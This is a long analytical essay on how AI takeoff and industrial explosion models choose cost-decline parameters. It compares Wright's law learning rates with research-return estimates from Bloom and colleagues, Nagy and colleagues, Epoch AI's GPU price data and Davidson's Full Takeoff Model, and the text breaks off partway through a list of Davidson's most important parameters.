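# Learning-Rate Assumptions in AI Takeoff and Industrial Explosion Models

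## Learning rates, research returns and doubling times

Models of AI takeoff estimate how long the world will take to get from AI that automates a modest share of human work to AI that automates all of it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts the clock when AI can readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and stops it when AI can take over all of them. His simulations give a median of about three years. Models of an industrial explosion estimate how fast the stock of machines can grow once AI and robots can build factories, chips and more robots, and human labour no longer limits growth. Falling costs set much of the pace in both. Davidson calculates the computing power behind the largest training run by multiplying the dollars spent, the quality of the software, and FLOP per dollar (the arithmetic operations that a dollar of chips buys),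 so cheaper chips speed up takeoff even on a flat budget. The link is more direct for robots and factories, because if making a machine takes half as much machine work, the same stock of machines copies itself twice as fast. Every such model therefore needs a rate at which chips, robots and factories get cheaper, and the rate chosen depends on what the modeller thinks makes them cheaper.

### Wright's law

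The oldest answer is that things get cheaper as people make more of them. Theodore Wright, an engineer in the American aircraft industry, reported in 1936 that the labour needed for an aeroplane fell by about 20% with every doubling of total production. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many products. They call it Wright's law, or the learning curve or experience curve, and write it as

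cost = a × N^(−b)

where N is cumulative output (every unit produced to date), a is the cost of the first unit and b is the experience exponent. To see what b means, double N. The new cost divided by the old one is (2N)^(−b) / N^(−b), which equals 2^(−b). N has dropped out, so the percentage fall is the same between the hundredth and two-hundredth unit as between the millionth and two-millionth. That percentage is the learning rate:

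learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Some modellers instead state how many times cumulative output must double for cost to halve. This number is 1/b, because after n doublings cost is 2^(−bn) of its original level, which equals one half when bn = 1.

| Doublings per halving | Experience exponent b | Learning rate | Cost left after ten doublings (about 1,000-fold growth in cumulative output) |
|---|---|---|---|
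| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 29% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 13% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7% | 50% |

The last column matters because takeoff and industrial explosion models run their curves over very large increases in output. Learning rates of 21% and 13% look close, but after a thousandfold expansion one leaves a tenth of the original cost and the other a quarter. (Older business writing often quotes the complement of the learning rate, so an "85% curve" has a learning rate of 15%.)

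The formula does not include calendar time. A new product with few units made so far can double its cumulative output in months, while a product with flat yearly sales needs twice as long for each doubling as for the one before. A modeller has to add a forecast of output to get a price path. In an industrial explosion, the machines themselves produce that output, which creates a feedback loop.

In a toy model, machines spend all their time making more machines, none wears out, and the stock takes one year to double the first time. With no learning, every later doubling also takes a year, so ten doublings take ten years. With a 20% learning rate, each machine takes 20% less machine work to build after each doubling, so the second doubling takes 0.8 years and the third 0.64. Ten doublings then take about 4.5 years, compared with 6.5 years at a 10% learning rate. If the 20% rate continued forever,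 the stock in the model would become infinite after five years. This can't happen in reality because machines wear out, materials and energy run short, and fast expansion brings adjustment costs, the extra cost per unit of raising production quickly. Still, any learning rate above zero makes growth in the toy model accelerate, and the effect is larger over longer runs.

A learning rate also depends on what counts as the same product. Wright studied improvements in manufacturing a fixed aircraft design and excluded gains from new designs, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes, but later researchers often fit his formula to whole industries. The two approaches give very different rates for space launch. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) assembled 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025 and found that the average cost of a kilogram to orbit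 fell by 21.2% with each doubling of cumulative payload, but by only about 6% within a single rocket family. Much of the industry's gain came from payload moving to cheaper rockets, and before 1995 costs within families rose. A modeller who uses a 20% learning rate for robots based on industry-wide curves is therefore assuming that better designs will keep arriving, because practice with one design has reduced costs much less, at least in rockets.

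### Progress that depends on research

The other approach ties progress to research effort and leaves units out. Its usual form goes back to the growth economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion and note that economists have since applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine. With A for efficiency (FLOP per dollar, in the case of chips) and R for research input per year, it reads

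growth rate of A = θ × A^(−φ) × R^λ

θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ captures what happens when more people work on a problem at once. At λ = 1, twice the research gives twice the pace; below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ captures the effect of past progress on future progress. A positive φ means that each improvement makes the next one harder, because people find the easy ideas first. Economists call this "fishing out", and a negative φ, where old ideas help to find new ones, "standing on shoulders". Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses this equation for FLOP per dollar in its economic model, *GATE* (2025), with dollars of hardware research investment as the input. Notation varies a good deal: Erdil and colleagues write β for φ, and many growth economists put φ into the equation with the opposite sign, so a value from another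 source may need converting before use.

Only the ratio of the two exponents matters in the long run. Suppose research grows at a constant rate and efficiency has settled into constant growth too. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant as well. But A^(−φ) shrinks at φ times the growth rate of A, while R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R. They cancel only if

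φ × (growth of A) = λ × (growth of R), or (growth of A) / (growth of R) = λ/φ

Efficiency converges to this path because its growth slows when it is growing faster than the path, as A^(−φ) then falls faster than R^λ rises, and speeds up when it is growing more slowly. Each doubling of research input therefore eventually yields λ/φ doublings of efficiency. For chips, this ratio is the returns to hardware research.

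Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is the standard case. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated that transistor density grew 35% a year, and that sustaining this rate took an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers since the early 1970s, which is growth of roughly 7% a year. With λ set to 1, φ is 7/35 = 0.2, so a doubling of researchers yields five doublings of density. When φ is above zero, progress keeps slowing if research effort stops growing. To maintain its pace, a model of this type therefore needs research to keep expanding, whether through more money, more people or AI systems that do the work.

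Research returns and learning rates are closely related. If λ = 1, solving the equation shows that A is proportional to (cumulative research)^(1/φ) once efficiency is far above its starting level. Cost is the inverse of efficiency, so this is Wright's law with cumulative research in place of cumulative units and 1/φ in place of b. For Bloom and colleagues' chips the exponent is 5, which would make the "learning rate" 97% per doubling of cumulative research. That rate would be implausible per doubling of units, and is plausible for research only because research grew so much more slowly than output.

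When research grows steadily, yearly and cumulative research grow at the same rate, so the choice of input matters only when that growth changes, and it matters a lot when research jumps, as it does in a takeoff. After a long period of 7% growth, the cumulative stock equals about fourteen years of current research. If yearly research doubled overnight and stayed at the new level, the stock would take about seven years to double, compared with ten on the old path. A modeller who applied a return of 5 directly to yearly research would predict chips 32 times better immediately, which is a serious error in a takeoff that lasts about three years.

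### Units, research or time

The remaining candidate for what drives costs down is calendar time. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year, regardless of how much people build or spend. On this view, an industrial explosion would not make costs fall any faster.

All three views are special cases of the Jones equation. Setting φ and λ to zero gives the calendar-time view, in which the growth rate is θ. Wright's law sets λ to 1 and treats the number of units produced each year as the research input. Under Wright's law, efficiency grows at b times yearly output divided by cumulative output. Cumulative output is proportional to A^(1/b), so φ equals 1/b, the number of doublings of cumulative output needed to halve cost.

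Transistors illustrate the difference. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) includes 38 years of data on them. On average, the natural logarithm of cost fell by 0.498 a year and that of cumulative output rose by 0.582, so cost fell 39% a year and cumulative output grew 79%. For research input, I use 7% growth a year as an illustration, based on Bloom and colleagues' chip data. Dividing the fall in cost by the growth of each driver gives the following.

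| Assumed driver | Growth of the driver | Parameter that fits the price history |
|---|---|---|
| Units built | 79% a year | b = 0.86: a learning rate of about 45%, or 1.2 doublings per halving |
| Research input | 7% a year | λ/φ = 7: seven halvings of cost per doubling of research |
| Calendar time | one year per year | cost falls 39% a year and halves every 17 months |

Each row fits past prices equally well, but the choice of cost driver changes the forecast when output growth speeds up. Suppose the logarithmic growth rate of cumulative output doubles for five years while research grows as before. If cumulative output drives cost, transistors end up at 0.7% of their starting price. If research or time drives it, they end up at 8%, twelve times as expensive.

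The historical record gives only weak evidence about which driver is right. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, fitted competing laws to early data for 62 technologies and checked the forecasts against later data. Wright's law did best, with the calendar-time law close behind, and the technologies differed from one another about ten times as much as the laws did. A law based on yearly output alone did worse at short horizons, which suggests some learning beyond economies of scale. The top two laws nearly tied because each implies the other when cost falls exponentially and cumulative output grows exponentially, with b equal to the ratio of the two rates, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case.

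Space launch grew less steadily, with fast growth in the 1960s and again recently, and the laws fit its costs slightly differently. Terzi and Nicoli's units-based curve explains 79% of the variation in cost, and their calendar-time curve explains 74%. The estimated yearly fall in cost also depends on the method. The calendar-time fit gives 2.9%, while the first and last years of their series (87,023 and 3,868 dollars per kilogram) imply about 4.7%.

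The effect of research is harder to test, because people disagree about what to count as research input. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where the input could be the few people working on the leading engines or everyone who writes game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one. Spending is also an imperfect measure, since part of a doubled budget may go to higher wages. They report that often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than setting λ = 0, which assumes research has no effect. This result reflects short and noisy data more than it reflects the effect of research, but it means that modellers choose research as the driver largely on prior grounds.

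The units-based view also assumes that higher output lowers costs, but some of the correlation may run the other way, because cheaper products sell more. Lafond and colleagues raise this possibility but set it aside to keep their method simple. It hardly matters for business-as-usual forecasts, but it matters a great deal for a model of an industrial explosion, which pushes output far above its old trend and assumes that costs will fall as a result. If part of the historical b reflects demand responding to price, the model overstates how much cheaper the extra robots will be.

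Modellers can convert between research returns and learning rates all the same, provided they say what they are assuming. Both parameters describe the same fall in cost, so

b = (λ/φ) × (growth of research input) / (growth of cumulative output)

For transistors this is 7.1 × 0.07 / 0.582, which gives the 0.86 in the table. The conversion holds only while research and output keep growing in the same proportion as in the past. It would fail if robot production grew very quickly while the number of engineers stayed the same, or if millions of AI researchers improved chips that factories could not yet produce in bulk.

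## The cost data the models borrow

People who model AI takeoff or an industrial explosion rarely measure learning rates themselves and take most of their numbers from two studies. Nagy and colleagues used 62 cost histories to show how far cost fell with each doubling of output. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in chips, farming, medicine and the whole American economy, which shows how much progress came with each doubling of research. Both studies cover decades of fairly steady growth, and a takeoff or an industrial explosion would break that pattern.

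### Sixty-two cost histories

Nagy and colleagues chose technologies for their database based on data availability. Each technology needed at least ten consecutive years of figures for both production and unit cost (or price), and the product had to serve the same function throughout. The series run for 10 to 39 years and cover chemicals, computer hardware, energy and other products, including transistors, aluminium, refined cane sugar, beer and solar panels. Failed products seldom have ten years of records, and yearly production rarely fell much in the data, so the results describe technologies that caught on. That suits a model of an industrial explosion, which assumes that robots catch on, but it makes the database a poor guide to whether a new product will get cheaper at all.

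Nagy and colleagues started with six laws for predicting cost. They scored each hindcast, a forecast for years that had already happened, by the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs.

| Law | What cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore (general form) | Calendar time |
| Wright | Cumulative output |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative output up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Output in the current year |
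| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current output and earlier cumulative output |
| Nordhaus | Calendar time and cumulative output |

The Nordhaus law fitted past data well but forecast badly, so it was dropped. The other five laws produced 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law forecast best, by a narrow margin. Errors under the calendar-time law grew slightly faster with the length of the forecast, and the difference was on the edge of statistical significance.

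Wright's law also had an advantage in the test. It forecasts cost from cumulative output, and the test used the output that industries went on to achieve. A real forecaster would have to predict that output, which would add errors, whereas the calendar-time law needs only the date. This matters less for an industrial explosion model, which also calculates output.

The curves had a similar shape across the groups but differed in steepness, with information technology improving quickly and beer and offshore gas pipelines more slowly. Hardware's lead shrinks after accounting for growth in output. Nagy and colleagues projected that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, a fall of about 0.11 a year in the logarithm of cost. Production of solar panels was then doubling about every three years, or growing 0.23 a year in logarithms. Dividing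 the first rate by the second, as for transistors, gives b ≈ 0.5, a learning rate of about 28%, though rounding in the two prices means it could be anywhere from about 20% to 36%. Transistor costs fell four and a half times as fast as solar costs, but transistor output also grew two and a half times as fast, so the transistor exponent of 0.86 is less than twice as large. A chemical whose cost fell 3% a year while its cumulative output grew 6% would have the same exponent as solar panels, even though its cost would be falling much more slowly.

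Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled the cost of each of 53 technologies as a random walk with a steady downward drift. After rescaling, the forecast errors for many technologies and time horizons followed a single distribution, but the drift differed between technologies. A forecaster can therefore use other products to estimate the likely size of the error, but needs the product's own history to estimate how fast its cost will fall, and a new kind of robot has no such history.

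### Why output and time are hard to separate

Suppose that cost falls for two reasons at once. It falls at a rate α because time passes (other industries make discoveries that this one can use, for example), and it falls with exponent β as cumulative output grows. If cumulative output grows at a constant rate g, the total yearly fall in the logarithm of cost is

m = α + β × g

Historical data determine m and g but not α and β, because a smaller β with a larger α fits the same price history exactly. For transistors, m is 0.498 and g is 0.582, and the table shows three of the many pairs of α and β that fit. The last column gives the extra fall in cost if producers completed ten more doublings of output by the same date than the trend would have given.

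| Share of the fall due to time | α | β | Extra fall in cost from ten additional doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.86 | About 380-fold |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.43 | About 19-fold |
| All | 0.50 | 0 | None |

This also explains why the Nordhaus law forecast so poorly. Its regression estimates separate effects for time and output, but the two moved together, so small fluctuations in the data determine how much of the change in cost is attributed to each. The forecast goes wrong as soon as those fluctuations change.

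More data of the same kind would not help much. As Nagy and colleagues point out, separating the laws takes enough cases in which production did not grow exponentially, and their database lacks them. Lafond and colleagues found that the forecast errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and similar size. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but they put little weight on this because they had few forecasts that long. Nagy and colleagues also found that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, which a law with a constant yearly rate cannot reproduce. The evidence leans towards output having some effect of its own, but it barely constrains the size of β. A model that uses the whole historical exponent is assuming the top row of the table.

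### Research effort behind the numbers 3 and 0.2

Bloom and colleagues published the final version of their study in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. To compare chip research across decades, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average earnings of American men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired. Dividing by earnings removes the effect of rising wages and, to some extent, adjusts for talent, since less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total.

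The result measures the research that firms paid for in a given year and does not add up earlier years. For output, Bloom and colleagues used the number of transistors on a chip, which they assumed grew at a constant 35% a year, so their chip figure does not measure cost directly.

Using cumulative rather than annual research would give a somewhat different answer unless annual research had already been growing at 7% a year for decades before 1971. Chip research was young then and may well have been growing faster. If it had been growing at 14% a year, cumulative research in 1971 would have equalled about seven years of research at the 1971 rate, compared with about fourteen years at the 2014 rate in 2014. Cumulative research would then have grown 36-fold while annual research grew 18-fold, and each doubling of cumulative research would have brought about 4 doublings of density instead of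 5.

Bloom and colleagues used the same method in each case to estimate the exponent φ, the number of times yearly research must double for efficiency to double once. It is 0.2 for Moore's law and about 3 for the whole economy, where efficiency means total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital). For the economy, the 2017 working paper has 3.4, and Erdil and colleagues put the central estimate in the published version at 3.1. Doubling the economy's productivity has therefore taken roughly eight times as much yearly research, while doubling transistor density has taken about 15% more.

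This calculation does not use units of output, which is easy to forget when its figures appear next to Wright's law estimates, as they do in the industrial explosion estimate by the research organisation Forethought. Reading 0.2 as doublings of output per halving of cost would raise the transistor learning rate from 45% to 97%. For the whole economy, the same misreading makes the learning rate too low. American output has grown at roughly 3% a year over the long run and productivity at about 1.5%, so output doubled twice for each doubling of productivity, which implies a learning rate of 29%. The misreading would assume three doublings of output and give 21%.

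The chip figure also depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions, and dividing 35% by the research growth rate under each one shows how much the return varies.

| Research included | Rise in yearly research, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | φ | Doublings of density per doubling of yearly research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's research, weighted by its share of patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
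| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| All research by chip specialists, with conglomerates at reduced weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |

The Intel row is the least informative, because Intel was tiny in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research. The other rows are all defensible, but they differ by more than half.

Chips are also an unusual case. Bloom and colleagues' estimates range from 3.7 to 7.2 for corn, soybeans and wheat, and from about 0.9 to 1.8 for large samples of American companies. (The cotton estimate is 2.5 on one measure of research and negative on another, meaning that progress got easier.) Research productivity fell quickly in semiconductors only because firms expanded chip research so quickly. Robots combine chips with motors, gears and metalwork, so there is no obvious reason to pick the chip value of 0.2 for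 them over 3. At 3, each halving of cost would take fifteen times as many doublings of research.

### The price of AI chips

Takeoff models need FLOP per dollar, which transistor density measures only indirectly. Epoch AI estimated a more direct trend from 470 models of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It measured operations per second per dollar of hardware, which grows at the same rate as FLOP per dollar as long as chips stay in use for the same length of time.

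| GPUs included | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| 26 that researchers commonly used for machine learning | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| 57 with the best price-performance in the month | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 |

Epoch AI regards a doubling time of about 2.5 years as the most reliable figure. It suspects that the faster rate for machine-learning GPUs partly reflects laboratories buying better GPUs over time, rather than faster progress in the hardware. Its main estimate for a tenfold improvement is 8.2 years, while earlier estimates for various processors ranged from about five to fifteen years. The data contradict "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which implies a doubling every 1.1 years. The series ends in 2021, before the surge in spending on AI chips, and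 describes the record that modellers had when they built the first detailed takeoff models.

A doubling time of 2.46 years means growth of 28% a year. Dividing that by 7% growth in research gives a return of 4, compared with 5 for transistor density and 7 for transistor cost. All three figures are for the same industry, so the choice of output measure alone can change the return by a factor of almost two. The estimate of 4 is rough because the research series ends in 2014 and covers far more than GPUs.

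Epoch AI's regression uses only release dates, so a modeller would also need the total computing power that manufacturers had shipped to turn the trend into a learning rate. If that total doubled every year, b would be 0.41 and the learning rate about 25%. If it doubled every two years, the learning rate would be about 43%. The same price history implies a higher learning rate if shipments grew more slowly, because fewer doublings account for the same fall in price.

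### Problems in estimating research returns

All these returns come from dividing one growth rate by another. Davidson's 2023 model uses this method, and Bloom and colleagues use a closely related one. Erdil and colleagues call it the naive method and consider it adequate for a rough estimate if inputs and outputs are growing steadily.

Erdil and colleagues use Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers keep unusually good records, to show what can go wrong. They measure research input by the number of tests that volunteers' computers complete each day, and efficiency by how much less computing the program needs for the same playing strength. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23% a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4. They then fitted the full Jones equation, with random jumps to allow for sudden advances such as Stockfish's adoption of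 neural networks in 2020. This gave a return of 0.83, about a third as large, with λ ≈ 0.39 and φ ≈ 0.48.

The gap makes sense if Stockfish had not yet reached its long-run path. In the Jones equation, a small difference between actual growth and the long-run path shrinks at a yearly rate of λ times the growth of research. For Stockfish that rate is about 9%, so half the difference remains after nearly eight years, and the data cover only about eleven. Chips are a safer case because, with λ = 1 and research growing 7% a year, the difference halves in ten years and the data cover 43. But if the true λ for chips were nearer 0.4, halving would take about 25 years, and the return of 5 could still be too high.

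λ is hard to estimate from the data because research and efficiency tend to rise together. The two series have a correlation of 0.974 in the data Bloom and colleagues used for the American economy. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of these observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent data points would. They can estimate the ratio λ/φ much more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, as long as research has some positive effect. This corresponds to four doublings of research per doubling of productivity, slightly more than Bloom and colleagues found.

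The ratio of λ to φ is enough to forecast efficiency when research grows steadily, but forecasting a takeoff requires each exponent separately. Suppose one version of the chip industry has λ = 1 and φ = 0.2, and another has λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1. Both have a return of 5, so 7% research growth produces 35% efficiency growth in either one, and historical data from steady growth could not distinguish them. If yearly research jumped tenfold overnight and stayed there, as it might if AI systems took over chip design, efficiency would improve 290-fold over three years in the industry with λ = 1. It would improve only 18-fold in the one with λ = 0.5, because the extra researchers would mostly duplicate one another's work. Without the jump, neither industry would improve more than threefold in that time.

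Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 partly because their wage adjustment already accounts for declining talent, and partly because there is no consensus on another value. They also suggest that sudden expansions of research cause more duplication than gradual ones. If so, a value of λ that fits the gradual growth in their data would be too high for a takeoff.

Causation is also hard to establish. Bloom and colleagues think that chip research grew so fast because demand for better chips was growing fast. Firms also spend more in fields where progress looks likely, which can make estimates of research's effect too high. They may also spend more to rescue a slowing trend, which can make the estimates too low. Economists usually deal with this by finding an outside event that changed research spending and could not have affected progress in any other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for such an event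 for Stockfish but found none they trusted. Their Stockfish data do show a statistically significant effect of research, unlike the data for the whole American economy.

The choice of cases may also affect the results. Bloom and colleagues looked into many more cases than they reported, and kept those where they could match a research series to an output. They dropped the price of light, for example, because they could not add up all the relevant research, which included work on generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Robots would pose the same problem, since work on batteries, motors, sensors, chips and software all lowers the cost of a useful robot.

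### Factories that build factories, and general-purpose robots

None of these datasets cover the events that an industrial explosion model describes. No factory has yet built another factory without human labour, so there is no cost history for that process. General-purpose robots, which could move between tasks as human workers do, are too new to have ten unbroken years of cost and production figures for a product with a settled function. Industrial robot arms have a longer price record, but they do a narrower range of tasks.

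The doubling time of the machine stock depends on the machine work needed to build a machine, but Nagy and colleagues measure the cost of other products in inflation-adjusted dollars, which cover wages as well as machinery and materials. Some past savings came from replacing workers with machines, which lowers a product's dollar cost but increases the machine work that goes into it. An economy where machines already do all the work no longer has that source of savings. The machine work needed to build a machine may also have fallen more slowly than its price.

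Rapid growth in the past also took place one industry at a time. Transistor output grew 79% a year for decades, as fast as many industrial explosion scenarios require, but transistor makers drew their electricity, buildings, chemicals and engineers from a much larger economy that was growing a few percent a year. In an industrial explosion, suppliers would have to grow as fast as their customers, and mining, power and construction firms would all need to learn faster than they ever have. The whole-economy estimate of about 3 includes those industries, but it comes from a period when research grew 4 or 5% a year and people did most of the work.

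## Chip improvement in the Full Takeoff Model and its successors

Davidson's median estimate of about three years for AI takeoff comes from a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. In the model, the "effective compute" of the largest training run is the product of chip spending, FLOP per dollar and software quality. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them. Takeoff therefore lasts roughly as long as the world takes to increase effective compute 10,000-fold, through some combination of more chip spending, more FLOP per dollar and better software.

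Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, which Davidson's model extends, continued the past trend and had FLOP per dollar double every 2.5 years until it neared a maximum. Davidson made progress depend on research instead, so chips improve faster when the world spends more on designing them or when AI does some of the design work. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three production functions, for goods and services, software research and hardware research. Each combines human labour, physical capital and AI systems running on the available chips. The output of hardware research adds to a running total, which determines chip performance:

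FLOP per dollar = constant × (cumulative research)^r

This is the Jones equation with λ = 1 and r = 1/φ. Every doubling of cumulative research gives r doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

### Where the return of 5.2 comes from

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates r by dividing the growth of FLOP per dollar by the growth of cumulative research spending. For spending, he uses Bloom and colleagues' semiconductor figures, extended past 2015 and corrected for inflation. He takes long-run prices at three dates (1970, 2008 and 2018) from Cotra's report and GPU prices from Epoch AI's trend.

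| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research spending | Return r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% a year | 7.9% a year | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson's median is 5.2, meaning that FLOP per dollar doubles 5.2 times each time cumulative research spending doubles. This is a 37-fold increase, but at 5.4% annual growth, cumulative spending takes 13 years to double. Each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 14% more research than the last.

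Slower research growth explains only part of the slowdown in FLOP per dollar growth after 2008. If the return had stayed at 7.1, the drop in research growth from 8.5% to 5.4% would have cut the growth of FLOP per dollar from 61% to 38%, but it fell to 23%. Either research became less productive, or something else had contributed to the growth before 2008. The GPU estimate is only partly specific to GPUs because its spending figure covers the whole semiconductor industry. That figure is the same 5.4% that Davidson uses for 2008 to 2018, although the GPU prices cover a longer period.

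Davidson's model starts from about $80 billion of semiconductor research in 2022, but he also considers broader and narrower counts. Adding computing and electronics would raise the base to perhaps $400 billion, leaving less room for spending to grow. Counting only AI chip design would shrink it to a few billion dollars, which has grown faster recently and has more room to grow. Davidson thinks the narrow count matters more over short periods, when designers can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. He thinks the broad count matters more over long periods, when progress needs new kinds of hardware. He concludes that the model may understate chip progress at first and overstate it later.

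### Why extra spending takes years to reach chip prices

In the model, investors and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential once it can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Spending on hardware research then grows 17% a year, up from 4 or 5%. Davidson chose 17% after looking at other rapid expansions in research spending. American defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and research spending at Nvidia and at ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, grew 19% and 17% a year from 2016 to 2021. He would be surprised by anything below 8% or above 35%.

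With a return of 5, cumulative spending that grows 5% a year gives 25% growth in FLOP per dollar, and 17% would give 85%. But a jump in the growth of *yearly* spending does not immediately change the growth of *cumulative* spending. The growth rate of the total, c, is this year's spending divided by everything spent so far. After a long period of 5% growth, the total equals twenty years of spending at the current rate, so c is one twentieth. On the day yearly spending starts to grow faster, it is still one twentieth of the total. From then on, c changes at the rate

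c × (g − c)

where g is the growth rate of yearly spending. With g at 17%, c starts at 5% and climbs along an S-shaped curve:

c = 17% / (1 + 2.4 × e^(−0.17t))

where t is the number of years since the change.

| Years after the change | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 25% | 2.8 years |
| 3 | 7.0% | 35% | 2.0 years |
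| 5 | 8.4% | 42% | 1.7 years |
| 8 | 10.5% | 53% | 1.3 years |
| 15 | 14.3% | 72% | 1.0 years |
| Long run | 17% | 85% | 0.8 years |

Cumulative growth passes 10% after 7.2 years. It takes 9 years if spending starts from 4% growth, and Davidson gives about 8.

Most of the increase arrives long after a three-year takeoff has ended. On these numbers, FLOP per dollar rises 2.4-fold in the three years after wake-up, compared with 2.1-fold if spending growth had not increased. Applying 85% growth from the first day would give a 13-fold rise.

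Davidson suspects that this part of the model improves chips too slowly, because companies might raise spending sharply at the start. If yearly research doubled overnight and then grew 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would rise about fivefold in three years. He is unsure whether the industry could use that much money well, since it would need to find and train many new specialists. His forecast is for growth in real research, so spending that only raised salaries would not count.

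### AI as a hardware researcher

AI that does research can produce such a jump. In a simple version of Davidson's automation model, AI that performs half of all research tasks doubles research output by freeing people to concentrate on the other half. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, which raises output further, up to about eightfold, where the remaining human tasks limit it. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and 2.

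The growth rate of cumulative research is the yearly flow divided by the total, so a sudden rise in the flow speeds up progress at once. Progress speeds up by less than research rises, because the model raises research to the power of λ, a "parallelisation penalty" that Davidson sets at 0.7. Doubling research therefore makes progress 1.6 times as fast. If AI automated half of the research tasks overnight, growth in FLOP per dollar would jump from 25% a year to between about 40% and 107%. Automation in the model is gradual, but it still avoids most of the delay that slows the effect of extra spending.

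Davidson reports the median doubling times from his 10,000 simulations at several points before full automation. The last column below shows how fast cumulative research would have to grow to produce each doubling time, calculated by dividing the implied growth rate by a return of 5.2.

| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | Doubling time of software efficiency | Growth of cumulative research implied by FLOP per dollar |
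|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 4.3% a year |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 4.9% |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 11% |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 44% |

Human spending that grows 17% a year cannot make the total grow faster than 17%, so most of the speed in the final year must come from AI systems doing research. The 44% figure is a minimum because the model lowers the return as chips approach physical limits.

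### Chip production without a learning curve

In the model, research improves chips, and a separate assumption sets how many are made. After wake-up, spending on chips grows 22% a year, doubling about every three years. Davidson got this rate by averaging rough ranges from three comparisons: the growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC, the growth of wartime munitions production, and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. Economic growth adds to this rate, so if world output grows 7% a year instead of 3%, spending on chips grows four percentage points faster.

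To separate chip quantity from chip quality, he assumes that chip prices are constant, so extra spending always buys more chips and any rise in FLOP per dollar comes from better chips. He calls this a "bold assumption" and admits that this part of the framework feels conceptually confused. Chip prices have probably risen over time, in which case some of the growth in spending paid for better chips. The model would then understate the contribution of research and somewhat overstate that of factory expansion. He guesses that the net effect is small.

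This model does not include Wright's law, so producing more chips does not make each chip cheaper. The omission makes little difference over a short takeoff. At 22% annual growth, cumulative chip output roughly doubles in three years, and a 20% learning rate would cut the cost of a chip by a fifth, while research alone makes computing 2.4 times cheaper over the same period. But over a thousandfold expansion of production, the same learning rate would cut costs by about 90%, and the model would not include that reduction.

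Leaving out learning from volume also affects the estimate of r, because the fit attributes all of the past fall in price to research. If rising production caused half of the fall, the return to research would be 2.6 instead of 5.2, and the model would overstate what AI chip designers can achieve and understate the value of new factories. Historical data cannot separate the two effects, because research and production grew together.

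### Why the hardware return ranks low

Davidson tested how much takeoff speed changes when one parameter moves from a conservative to an aggressive value while the others stay fixed. He ranks these seven as the most important:

1. the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks
2. the gap between that and the compute needed for 20% of tasks
3. the parallelisation penalty on research
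4. the return to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how strongly the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research
7. how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer

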